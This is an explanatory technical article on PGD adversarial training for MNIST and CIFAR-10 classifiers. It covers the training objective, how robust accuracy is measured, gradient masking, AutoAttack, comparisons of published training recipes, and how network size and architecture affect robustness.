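# Training settings for PGD adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and their effect on robust accuracy

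## What adversarial training does and how robust accuracy is measured

Adversarial training is a way of training a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, so that small deliberate changes to an image do not change its answer. Someone who can compute how an ordinary classifier's output depends on each pixel can often make it misclassify an image with changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples. Adversarial training generates new adversarial examples against the current network throughout training and trains the network on them instead of the original images.

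Much of the research uses two small datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, and CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Each sets aside 10,000 images for testing. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave adversarial training its usual form. It reports that networks trained without it correctly classified 99.2% of MNIST test images and 95.2% of CIFAR-10 test images when there was no attack. A simple attack cut accuracy on MNIST to 6.4%, and a stronger one cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.5%.

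### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ (the network's adjustable numbers) that make a loss small on average. The loss L(θ, x, y) is large when the network gives the correct label y of image x a low probability. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

Here δ is the change to the image, with one number per pixel and colour channel, and E is the average over images and labels. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ. It is 0.3 on MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Papers write the CIFAR-10 budget as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, depending on pixel scale and rounding. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. Training solves the outer minimization, which means finding weights that keep the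 average loss low even under that change.

Neither problem has a shape that guarantees a solution, so the case for going ahead was experimental. Mądry and colleagues attacked a handful of test images from 100,000 random starting points each and found that the runs ended at many different altered images with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than theirs, and that a network trained against their attack would therefore resist all the others.

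The outer problem is to lower the loss at the worst altered image, but that image changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, lets the trainer find the worst image, hold it fixed, and take an ordinary training step on it. Strictly, the theorem does not cover these networks, since their loss is not differentiable everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Still, the loss on attacked images falls steadily during training, which is evidence that this procedure works.

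### The training loop, step by step

In neural-network training, a batch is the group of images, often 128, that the network processes before each update of its weights, and an epoch is one pass through the whole training set. The learning rate sets the size of each update. Momentum carries part of the previous update into the next one, which smooths the updates. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each update. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network to a common mean and spread, using statistics from the current batch during training and stored averages at test time.

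The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), though strictly it is gradient ascent because it raises the loss. One pass of the training loop runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels.
2. Add to each pixel a random amount between −ε and ε.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. Keep only the sign, and move every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction.
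4. Project: clip any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keep it within the range of a valid image. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times.
5. Compute the loss on the altered batch and update the weights to lower it.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y)) ], where Π stands for the clipping.

With a budget of 8, a colour value of 120 in a CIFAR-10 image, on the scale from 0 to 255, may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2. In the example below, the random start puts the value at 115 and the gradient has the signs shown.

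| Step | Sign of gradient | After the move | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 117 | 117 |
| 2 | + | 119 | 119 |
| 3 | − | 117 | 117 |
| 4 | − | 115 | 115 |
| 5 | − | 113 | 113 |
| 6 | − | 111 | 112 |
| 7 | − | 110 | 112 |

The gradient's sign can flip at step 3 because the attack recomputes the gradient at each step, after all the other pixels have moved too. The pixel's value ends at the edge of its allowed range, as most do in a successful attack. The sign sets the direction of each step, and the gradient's steepness doesn't affect the step size.

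Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with seven steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. Running the attack from several random starts would multiply the computation again. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in doing so during training, since every image gets a new random start each time it appears.

### Why a robust accuracy needs its attack and its budget

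Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method is fast in every case, and exact methods do not scale to large networks (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). Researchers instead report the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under one particular attack. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may find changes that cause more images to be misclassified.

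Testing with a weak attack can greatly overstate a model's robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε. The network correctly classified 90.3% of clean images and 95.1% of images perturbed with FGSM, but 0.0% of images perturbed with seven steps of PGD.

The budget matters as much. On MNIST, an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn every image the same flat grey, so no classifier can do much better than guessing. Yet in 2015 Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy against FGSM at a budget of 0.7. Mądry and colleagues cited that figure as evidence that FGSM alone is not a reliable test. Their own MNIST network remained robust at budgets up to 0.3, the value used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger budgets.

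Their main results, for networks trained with PGD, show the same effect on a smaller scale.

| Test attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% | – |
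| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | – |

With several starts, the attack counts as successful on an image if any one run succeeds. On MNIST, extra starts and extra steps together lowered robust accuracy by 3.9 points, with the extra starts having the larger effect. Part of the reason may be that the training attack on MNIST used forty steps of 0.01, which can move a pixel by at most 0.4, while the allowed range is 0.6 wide. A pixel that starts near the wrong edge therefore cannot reach the opposite edge.

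On CIFAR-10, going from seven steps to twenty cost 4.2 points. Two papers could therefore report 50% and 46% for the same network.

Robust accuracy also depends on what the attacker knows about the network. All the figures in the table come from white-box attacks, which use the network's own gradients. When Mądry and colleagues used seven-step PGD on a separately trained copy to alter the CIFAR-10 images, the original network classified 64.2% of them correctly, compared with 50.0% under the white-box attack. They expected attackers without access to the gradients to be weaker in general.

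### The gap between PGD and Square on MNIST

That expectation failed on MNIST. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that uses only the network's class scores and computes no gradients. It first shifts each one-pixel-wide vertical stripe of the image by +ε or −ε. It then repeatedly picks a random square patch, sets the shift across the whole patch to +ε or −ε in each colour channel, and keeps the change only if it reduces the correct class's score relative to the highest score among the other classes. The patches shrink as the search continues.

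Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, tested their models with both kinds of attack. Their MNIST model was a small network, often called LeNet or LeNet5 in this literature, with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 1,024 units. They trained it at a budget of 0.4. The table shows accuracies, converted from the error rates they list, for this network and for a ResNet-18, a mid-sized residual network, which they trained on CIFAR-10. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

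| Test attack | LeNet, MNIST, ε = 0.4 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| PGD (50 steps on MNIST, 10 on CIFAR-10) | 91.4% | 45.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 89.1% | 45.0% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 84.8% | 42.7% |
| Auto-PGD, difference-of-logits loss | 85.3% | 43.4% |
| Square, 5,000 tries | 80.4% | 49.4% |

The MNIST network's robust accuracy is 91% under PGD and 80% under Square, an 11-point gap that is far larger than the variation between training runs (0.9 points for PGD and 0.5 for Square). Part of the gap comes from the PGD test's poorly chosen step size, which the paper's appendix gives as 0.1, ten times the step used in training. Auto-PGD closes more than half the gap. The remaining four or five points have another cause, because Square's random patches fool the network on some images where even a well-tuned gradient attack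 fails. On CIFAR-10 the order reverses, and Square is the weakest attack in the column.

A likely explanation is that MNIST networks learn to apply thresholds to pixels. Mądry and colleagues found that only three of the 32 filters in their network's first layer did anything, and that each of those had a single non-zero weight. A pixel had no effect below a certain brightness and produced a signal above it. Below the threshold, a tiny change to the pixel makes no difference, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not change the pixel, even where a jump of 0.3 would carry it across. The Square attack does make jumps of that size. Random restarts push some pixels over the threshold by chance, which would fit with their usefulness on MNIST. This explanation is an inference from the weights, and nobody has shown that it accounts for the whole gap.

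This problem is called gradient masking, which means that the gradients no longer lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist. The same MNIST model shows it more starkly under an ℓ2 budget, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel. Mądry and colleagues had reported quite good accuracy even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried a smaller budget of 2.5, at which PGD with one start left 69.2% of images correctly classified, PGD with 100 starts left 36.0%, and one run of Square left 2.4%.

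### AutoAttack

The usual remedy is to run several different attacks and count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four such attacks into AutoAttack.

The first is Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein named the fixed step size of plain PGD as one of two causes of many inflated results. Auto-PGD starts with a large step size, 2ε, and checks its progress at set points among its 100 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found.

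The second attack deals with the other culprit, the cross-entropy loss itself. This loss depends on the probability of the correct class, and when the network is extremely confident that probability rounds to 1 in computer arithmetic. The gradient is then zero everywhere. A network can reach this state merely by multiplying all its class scores by a large number, which changes none of its decisions. Croce and Hein replaced the loss with the difference of logits ratio (logits being the raw class scores z):

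DLR = −(z_correct − z_best wrong) / (z_highest − z_third highest)

With scores of 10, 8 and 2, and the first class correct, the ratio is −2/8, or −0.25. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change it. AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD on a targeted form of this loss, which steers the image towards a chosen wrong class, and tries nine wrong classes in turn. Changing the loss can greatly affect measured accuracy. One CIFAR-10 model in their tests had 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the second.

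The third, the fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's classification, again for nine target classes. The fourth, Square, makes a single run of 5,000 queries. AutoAttack applies the four in sequence, running each one only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed.

When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 models. AutoAttack also changed the rankings: Zhang and Xu had reported 68.7% for a 2020 CIFAR-10 defence, but it fell to 36.45%, below the 44.04% of Mądry's older model. The older model's result was less than two points below its 2017 figure under 20-step PGD, so the conjecture about gradient attacks has held up fairly well on CIFAR-10. On Mądry's MNIST model, AutoAttack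 reduced accuracy to 88.50%, and Square alone reduced it to 88.56%.

AutoAttack became the standard test partly because it was strong and had no settings to tune. Researchers testing their own defence have little reason to search hard for attack settings that break it, and AutoAttack fixes those settings for them. Croce and colleagues gave these reasons for basing RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, on AutoAttack. The ranking sets the CIFAR-10 budget at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the ranking as of July 2026, when it held 98 CIFAR-10 models at that budget, the latest from 2024. Their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.44%, and the best model reached 75.28%.

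PGD takes less compute than AutoAttack, and papers still report both. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, also uses PGD-10 to measure the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images. The results of the two tests still differ by more than many reported improvements. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists scores under both for robust classifiers of ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, at a budget of 4/255. For eleven of them, accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower than under PGD with 100 steps.

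The robust accuracy AutoAttack reports is only an upper bound on the true value. For one model, Croce and colleagues lowered it from 18.50% to 7.40% by giving Square 30 starts instead of one. They took this as a warning sign, since an attack that doesn't use gradients shouldn't beat those that do. AutoAttack now prints an alert whenever Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. Mądry's MNIST model would probably trigger the alert, as the best single gradient attack leaves it with 90.57% robust accuracy. AutoAttack scores on MNIST are therefore somewhat suspect, and scores from PGD alone are much more so.

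Training settings can cause gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review that includes a testing tool, cites work by Li and colleagues on TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty for changed predictions to the loss on clean images. In that work, some combinations of batch size, learning rate and penalty weight produced models with masked gradients. A change of settings can therefore raise a network's PGD score without making it harder to fool, so a gain measured with PGD alone needs checking against a different attack.

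## Two published recipes in full, and how much recipes differ

Repeating an adversarial training run requires its full recipe, which includes the network, the training attack, the optimiser and its settings, the length of training, and the rule for choosing which saved copy of the network (checkpoint) to keep. Papers often include only part of the recipe, and the rest has to be found in their code.

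The table below gives two recipes, one from Mądry and colleagues and one from *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018, revised 2020). *MMA Training* proposed a method that gives each image its own perturbation budget, but the table describes the ordinary PGD networks that Ding and colleagues trained at fixed budgets for comparison.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam are optimisers. SGD applies one learning rate to every weight, while Adam scales the update for each weight separately. WRN-28-4 is a WideResNet with 28 layers and four times as many filters per layer as a standard residual network.

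| Setting | Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | Ding and colleagues, MNIST | Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Ding and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 2 convolutional layers (32 and 64 filters), 1,024 hidden units | the same layers, called LeNet5 | residual network, 10 times the usual width | WRN-28-4 |
| Budget ε | 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.45 | 8/255 | 4/255 to 32/255, in steps of 4/255 |
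| Training attack | 40 steps of 0.01 | 40 steps of ε/16 | 7 steps of 2/255 | 10 steps of ε/4 |
| Optimiser | left to the code | Adam | SGD | SGD, momentum 0.9 |
| Learning rate | left to the code | 0.0001 | 0.1, cut at epochs 100 and 150 | 0.3, then 0.09, 0.03 and 0.009 from steps 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 |
| Batch size | left to the code | 50 | 128 | 128 |
| Length | left to the code | 100,000 steps | 80,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
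| Weight decay | left to the code | none listed | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Held-out images | none listed | 5,000 | none listed | 5,000 |
| Preprocessing | none listed | none | per-image standardisation | per-image standardisation |
| Augmentation | none listed | none listed | random crops and flips | none listed |

The main text of the 2017 paper describes the networks and attacks but gives no learning rate, batch size or number of steps. The code page for MNIST, *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), lists the step count and batch size in a configuration file. The table takes most of the missing CIFAR-10 values from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which compared the settings behind 21 published methods. The 80,000-step figure comes from Ding and colleagues, who tried a schedule of that length "following Madry".

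The name LeNet5 is misleading, because Ding's network is much larger than the LeNet-5 that LeCun and colleagues published in 1998. The 1998 network had 6 and 16 filters in its first two convolutional layers, and later layers of 120 and 84 units. Ding's network has the same layer sizes as Mądry's MNIST network, which Mądry and colleagues adapted from a TensorFlow tutorial.

The two recipes also set the attack's step size differently. Ding and colleagues used 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, so the steps add up to 2.5ε. The allowed range for a pixel is 2ε wide, so an attack starting at one edge can reach the other. Mądry's steps add up to less than that width on MNIST, as described earlier, and slightly less on CIFAR-10, where they total 14 colour values and the range is 16 wide.

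Ding and colleagues also replaced the cross-entropy loss inside the attack with one they called the soft logit margin:

log Σ exp(z_j) − z_correct, summing over the wrong classes j

where z stands for the class scores. For PGD this hardly matters. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss equals the gradient of the new loss multiplied by the total probability that the network gives to the wrong classes. That factor is positive and PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so both losses lead to the same steps. They could differ only where the network is so confident that the factor rounds to zero, which is the numerical problem that AutoAttack's second loss also avoids.

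To choose a checkpoint, Ding and colleagues estimated how far each held-out image was from the nearest point the network would misclassify, and kept the checkpoint with the largest average distance. They tuned the optimiser only a little. They tried several learning rates on each dataset, and on CIFAR-10 they also tried the longer schedule, which brought no improvement. On CIFAR-10, they used the same batch size and weight decay as Mądry.

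### Converting steps to epochs

Some papers measure training in steps, meaning weight updates, and others in epochs. The conversion is simple:

epochs = steps × batch size ÷ number of training images

The number of training images used to calculate epochs has to exclude any held out for choosing a checkpoint. Ding and colleagues trained on 55,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images. Their 100,000 steps of 50 images used 5,000,000 images, counting repeats, or about 91 epochs. On CIFAR-10, they trained on 45,000 of the 50,000 images, and their 50,000 steps of 128 images used 6,400,000 images, or about 142 epochs.

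Pang and colleagues list the same CIFAR-10 run as 128 epochs because they divide by all 50,000 images. They put the learning-rate cuts at epochs 51, 77 and 102, but with 45,000 images the cuts fall at about epochs 57, 85 and 114. Someone who copied the 128 epochs and also held out 5,000 images would make 45,000 updates instead of 50,000. Mądry's recipe runs for 80,000 steps of 128 images, or 204.8 epochs, which Pang and colleagues round to 200.

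Converting epochs to steps also helps when a paper uses both units. In one variant, Ding and colleagues raised the budget from zero to its target over 50 epochs, but they gave their learning-rate cuts in steps. Fifty epochs are about 17,600 steps, so the budget reached its target shortly before the first cut at step 20,000.

### Twenty-one recipes for CIFAR-10

Pang and colleagues' table covers methods published from 2017 to 2020, including Mądry's and Ding's. Some of these methods are not plain PGD training, and at least one uses a single attack step to save time. Below is the number of recipes that use each value.

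| Setting | Values, with the number of recipes |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.1 (14); 0.01 (3); 0.05, 0.2, 0.3, and a cycle between 0 and 0.2 (1 each) |
| Change in learning rate | sudden cuts (18); smooth decline along a cosine curve (2); one rise and fall (1) |
| Epochs | 200 (8); 120 (3); 100 (2); 30, 64, 76, 80, 105, 110, 128 and 300 (1 each) |
| Batch size | 128 (11); 256 (5); 50 (2); 32, 60 and 200 (1 each) |
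| Weight decay | 0.0002 (9); 0.0005 (8); 0.0001 (4) |
| Early stopping of training | yes (2); no (19) |
| Early stopping of the attack | yes (2); no (19) |
| Learning-rate warm-up | yes (2); no (19) |
| Budget warm-up | yes (2); no (19) |

Early stopping of training means ending the run before robust accuracy on new images falls, or keeping a checkpoint from before it fell. Early stopping of the attack means giving some images fewer attack steps. Warm-up starts either the learning rate or the perturbation budget low and raises it over the first epochs.

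Only the learning rate has a nearly standard value, 0.1, which two thirds of the recipes use. The recipes split almost evenly between weight decays of 0.0002 and 0.0005, and Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. Three rows, Mądry's and two from later papers, match in every column, so the 21 methods use 19 distinct recipes before counting differences in the network.

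The number of epochs understates how much recipes differ, because batch size varies too. One method that Pang and colleagues had published earlier in 2020 trained for 200 epochs with batches of 50, or 200,000 weight updates. The one-step method by Wong, Rice and Kolter trained for 30 epochs with batches of 128, or about 11,700 updates. The first method therefore used 17 times as many updates, though the one-step method was designed to be quick.

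At least one entry in the table is questionable. The table marks Ding's recipe as having no early stopping, but Ding and colleagues write in their appendix that they chose a checkpoint on held-out images in all their experiments. More than two of the recipes may therefore have involved choosing a checkpoint.

The table leaves out other differences. Pang and colleagues compared the code for TRADES with that of Rice, Wong and Kolter, whose 2020 study argued for early stopping. The TRADES code starts its attack from a small random change drawn from a normal distribution, while Rice's starts from a uniform random point in the allowed range. During the attack, batch normalisation uses stored averages in the TRADES code and statistics from the current batch in Rice's. Together with different weight decay, these details could shift robust accuracy by about five points.

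Pang and colleagues used most of Rice's settings in their experiments but shortened training to 110 epochs. Their default recipe is now a common starting point.

### Recipes in 2025 and 2026

Three papers from 2026 show how researchers now train with PGD on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna et al., 2026) studied which image features attacks exploit, and *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) compared the internal workings of different networks. Neither paper was about improving adversarial training, so their settings are a fair guide to what researchers use by default. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou et al., 2026) proposed a new training method, and the table gives the settings used for both that method and ordinary PGD training.

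| Setting | Pang and colleagues, 2020 default | Crawford and colleagues | Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18, WRN-34-10 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | WRN-28-4, WRN-34-10 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Epochs (cuts) | 110 (100, 105) | 200 (every 50) | 110 (55, 75, 90) | 200 (100, 150) |
| Batch size | 128 | not listed | 256 | not listed |
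| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Training attack | 10 steps of 2/255 | 7 steps of 1.6/255 | 10 steps of 2/255 | 10 steps of 2/255 |

All four use SGD with momentum and a budget of 8/255. Five other recent papers give enough detail to compare their settings with these. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) uses Pang's schedule, batch size and weight decay.

 

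*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* uses the same weight decay and ten-step attack but trains for 100 epochs, cutting the learning rate at epochs 80 and 90. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares methods that save time by using fewer attack steps, also trains for 100 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005, but it varies the learning rate in a single cycle instead of cutting it suddenly.

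The remaining two recipes differ more from the usual settings. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) trains a small network to imitate a larger robust one, using 300 epochs and the older weight decay of 0.0002. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains for 115 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0035, seven times the common value.

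Six of these eight recent recipes use a weight decay of 0.0005, compared with eight of the 21 in Pang's table, and at least seven use a learning rate of 0.1. PGD training now usually uses ten attack steps of 2/255. But no two of the eight recipes have both the same training length and the same learning rate cuts.

Choosing a checkpoint by its robust accuracy on held-out images has also become common. *FastAT Benchmark* sets aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) follows a shared benchmark protocol that also uses PGD-10 for selection. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses 1,024 images and a 20-step attack. With only 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, although comparing checkpoints on the same images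 cancels some of that noise.

MNIST has no comparable standard. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* uses seven PGD steps of size 0.1 for training, whereas Mądry and Ding both used forty much smaller steps.

The newer CIFAR-10 recipes give markedly higher robust accuracy than the 2017 one. Ye and colleagues' WRN-34-10, trained with ordinary PGD, is close in size to Mądry's wide network, and both papers tested with 20 PGD steps of 2/255. Robust accuracy was 55.2% for Ye's network and 45.8% for Mądry's on that test, and 51.8% and 44.0% under AutoAttack. Ye's network had lower clean accuracy, at 85.7% compared with 87.3% for Mądry's. The two recipes use the same learning rate, the same cuts to it and the same number of epochs, but Ye's uses a higher weight decay and three more attack steps in training. The software and other details also differ, so the gain cannot be attributed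 to any one setting.

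## Network size, architecture and activation function

The networks in these recipes range from ResNet-18, with 11 million weights, to WRN-34-10, with about 46 million. Adversarial training needs a larger network than ordinary training, partly for geometric reasons.

### Separating boxes instead of points

An ordinary classifier has to put each training image on the correct side of a boundary between classes, while a robust classifier has to do so for every image within the perturbation budget ε of each training image. Those images fill a box around the original, with sides 2ε long and one dimension for each pixel value.

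An example with two-pixel images shows why this is harder. Suppose one class has images at (0, 0) and (4, 4), and another has an image at (3, 1). The line x − y = 1 separates the two classes. If ε is 1, the box around (3, 1) runs from (2, 0) to (4, 2), and its corner at (2, 2) is halfway between the two images of the first class. Any straight line that leaves both of those images on one side also leaves (2, 2) on that side, so no straight line can classify both images and the whole box correctly. The boxes around the three images do not overlap, however, so a bent boundary can separate the classes. Mądry and colleagues argued from this kind of picture that robust classification needs a network with more capacity, meaning one that can represent more complicated boundaries.

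"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tests how network size affects robustness by training networks of different sizes on clean, FGSM and PGD images. The smallest MNIST network has 2 filters in its first convolutional layer, 4 in its second and 64 hidden units. Each larger network doubles all three numbers, and four doublings give the network used for the main results. On CIFAR-10, the paper compares a ResNet with a version ten times wider, which has 160, 320 and 640 filters in its three main groups of layers.

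With PGD training, the loss on attacked images fell as the networks grew. Among networks trained only on clean images, larger ones were slightly more accurate under FGSM, especially at small perturbation budgets. Adversarial images made on one network also became less effective against another as both grew. The smallest networks could learn to classify accurately from clean images, but with PGD training they gave every image the same class.

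### Collapse to a single class

An attack cannot change the output of a network that ignores its input. With ten equally common classes, such a network is right 10% of the time. If it gives every class a probability of one tenth, its loss is log 10, or about 2.303, on every image. A network that uses its input can have a much higher loss under attack. For instance, the loss is 4.6 when an attack pushes the probability of the correct class down to 1%. Mądry and colleagues explained the collapse by saying that a small network has too little capacity to be both accurate and robust, so training sacrifices accuracy.

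Liu and colleagues proved that when the attack budget ε is large enough, a linear classifier, whose class scores are weighted sums of the pixels, has the lowest adversarial training loss when every weight is zero. An attack that moves every pixel by ε can shift the difference between two class scores by ε times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes both this shift and the gap between a clean image's scores ten times larger, so rescaling the weights cannot help once the shift exceeds the gap.

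The proof does not extend to deep networks, but their weights usually start close to zero, so the same region could still trap them. Liu and colleagues found that with larger budgets, over the first 2,000 updates of training on CIFAR-10, the gradients were smaller, the weights moved less from their starting values, and the robust training error fell more slowly. On MNIST, they measured the loss at ten random settings of the weights, and it averaged 2.303 without an attack and 2.343 at a budget of 0.4. At the start of training, a network could therefore lower its loss under attack by ignoring the image.

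Their explanation of how a network gets stuck there involves ReLU, the activation function in most of these networks, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is dead if its value is negative for every training image, because its output is then always zero and its incoming weights receive no gradient. Adversarial training favours dead units because perturbations don't change their output. If every unit in one layer dies, no gradient reaches the earlier layers, so they stop learning. The later layers receive the same input for every image, so the network always gives the same answer. This is more likely in a narrow layer, where fewer units have to die.

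Liu and colleagues trained LeNets of several widths on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.4. Two narrow versions, one with 4 and 8 filters and the other with 8 and 16, failed to converge with a fixed budget but trained successfully when the budget rose gradually from zero. Good robust solutions therefore exist for these small networks, so lack of capacity cannot fully explain the failures. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work that obtained small robust networks by removing weights from large ones.

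Dead layers are a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of these failures, because the experiment recorded test error at each width but did not count dead units. The explanation also fits plain networks such as LeNet better than residual networks. Each residual block adds its output to its input, so the image can still affect the prediction even if a layer inside the block is dead.

### Architectures compared at the same settings

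Pang and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with their default recipe, so that only the architecture changed.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 6 | 84.0% | 53.8% | 48.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7 | 85.4% | 56.2% | 51.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 | 82.5% | 53.6% | 48.5% |
| SENet-18 | 11 | 82.2% | 54.0% | 48.7% |
| DPN26 | 12 | 83.7% | 53.9% | 48.5% |
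| WRN-34-10 | 48 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |
| WRN-34-20 | about 190 | 87.0% | 57.6% | 53.3% |

The table divides the weight counts from Pang and colleagues by four, because they are probably sizes in megabytes, at four bytes per weight. Pang and colleagues list 28.29 million for DenseNet-121, whereas Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, list 6.96 million. The count for WRN-34-20 is an estimate, based on doubling the width roughly quadrupling the number of weights.

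WRN-34-10 has about four times as many weights as ResNet-18, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 3.7 points higher. Quadrupling the weights again, with WRN-34-20, added only 1.1 points. Four of the five smaller networks scored within 0.2 points of each other, a difference too small to rank them.

The exception is DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. It came within 0.6 points of WRN-34-10 with about a seventh of the weights, although it may take longer to classify an image. Pang and colleagues took its accuracy as a sign that layer-skipping connections help adversarial training. Such connections are not enough on their own, since ResNet-18 also has them and scored three points lower.

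Huang and colleagues obtained a similar result for DenseNet-121. At the best checkpoint of each run, it reached 50.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.2% for WRN-34-12, which has 66 million weights. VGG-11, a network without skip connections, reached only 39.8% with 9 million weights. Liu and colleagues also found ResNet-18 more robust than a larger VGG network, but they trained the ResNet with SGD and the VGG with Adam, so the optimiser may account for part of the difference.

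These papers also show why robust accuracies from different training recipes are a poor basis for comparing architectures. Huang's WRN-34-12 is slightly wider than Pang's WRN-34-10, yet it scored three points lower under the same test. In Pang's experiments, lowering the weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 reduced WRN-34-10's robust accuracy to 46.4%, two points below the much smaller ResNet-18 trained with 0.0005.

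### Width and stability

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied width separately from depth. They trained WRN-34 networks on CIFAR-10 at widths 1, 5 and 10, three times each, and tested them with 20-step PGD.

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly and the attack cannot change the predicted class. Wu and colleagues measured the second condition separately as perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under attack, whether or not it is correct. With ordinary adversarial training, width had opposite effects on correctness and stability.

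| Width | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.3% | 66.5% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 85.8% | 62.2% | 50.9% |
| 10 | 85.6% | 61.6% | 50.1% |

A tenfold increase in width raised clean accuracy by eight points but robust accuracy by only two. The share of images with a stable but wrong answer fell from about 18% at width 1 to about 12% at width 10, while the share that the network classified correctly until the attack changed its answer grew from 29% to 36%.

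The stability of wide networks improves if the loss gives it more weight. Wu and colleagues used the following loss for each image:

clean loss + λ × (loss on the attacked image − clean loss)

When λ is 1, the clean loss cancels out, leaving ordinary adversarial training. When λ is 2, training minimises twice the attacked loss minus the clean loss, which penalises any rise in the loss under attack more heavily. The table gives the robust accuracy at each value of λ tested.

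| λ | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 47.99% | 50.87% | 50.12% |
| 1.25 | 49.24% | 53.10% | 51.97% |
| 1.50 | 49.11% | 54.15% | 53.25% |
| 1.75 | 48.32% | 54.36% | 53.65% |
| 2.00 | 47.44% | 54.10% | 55.78% |

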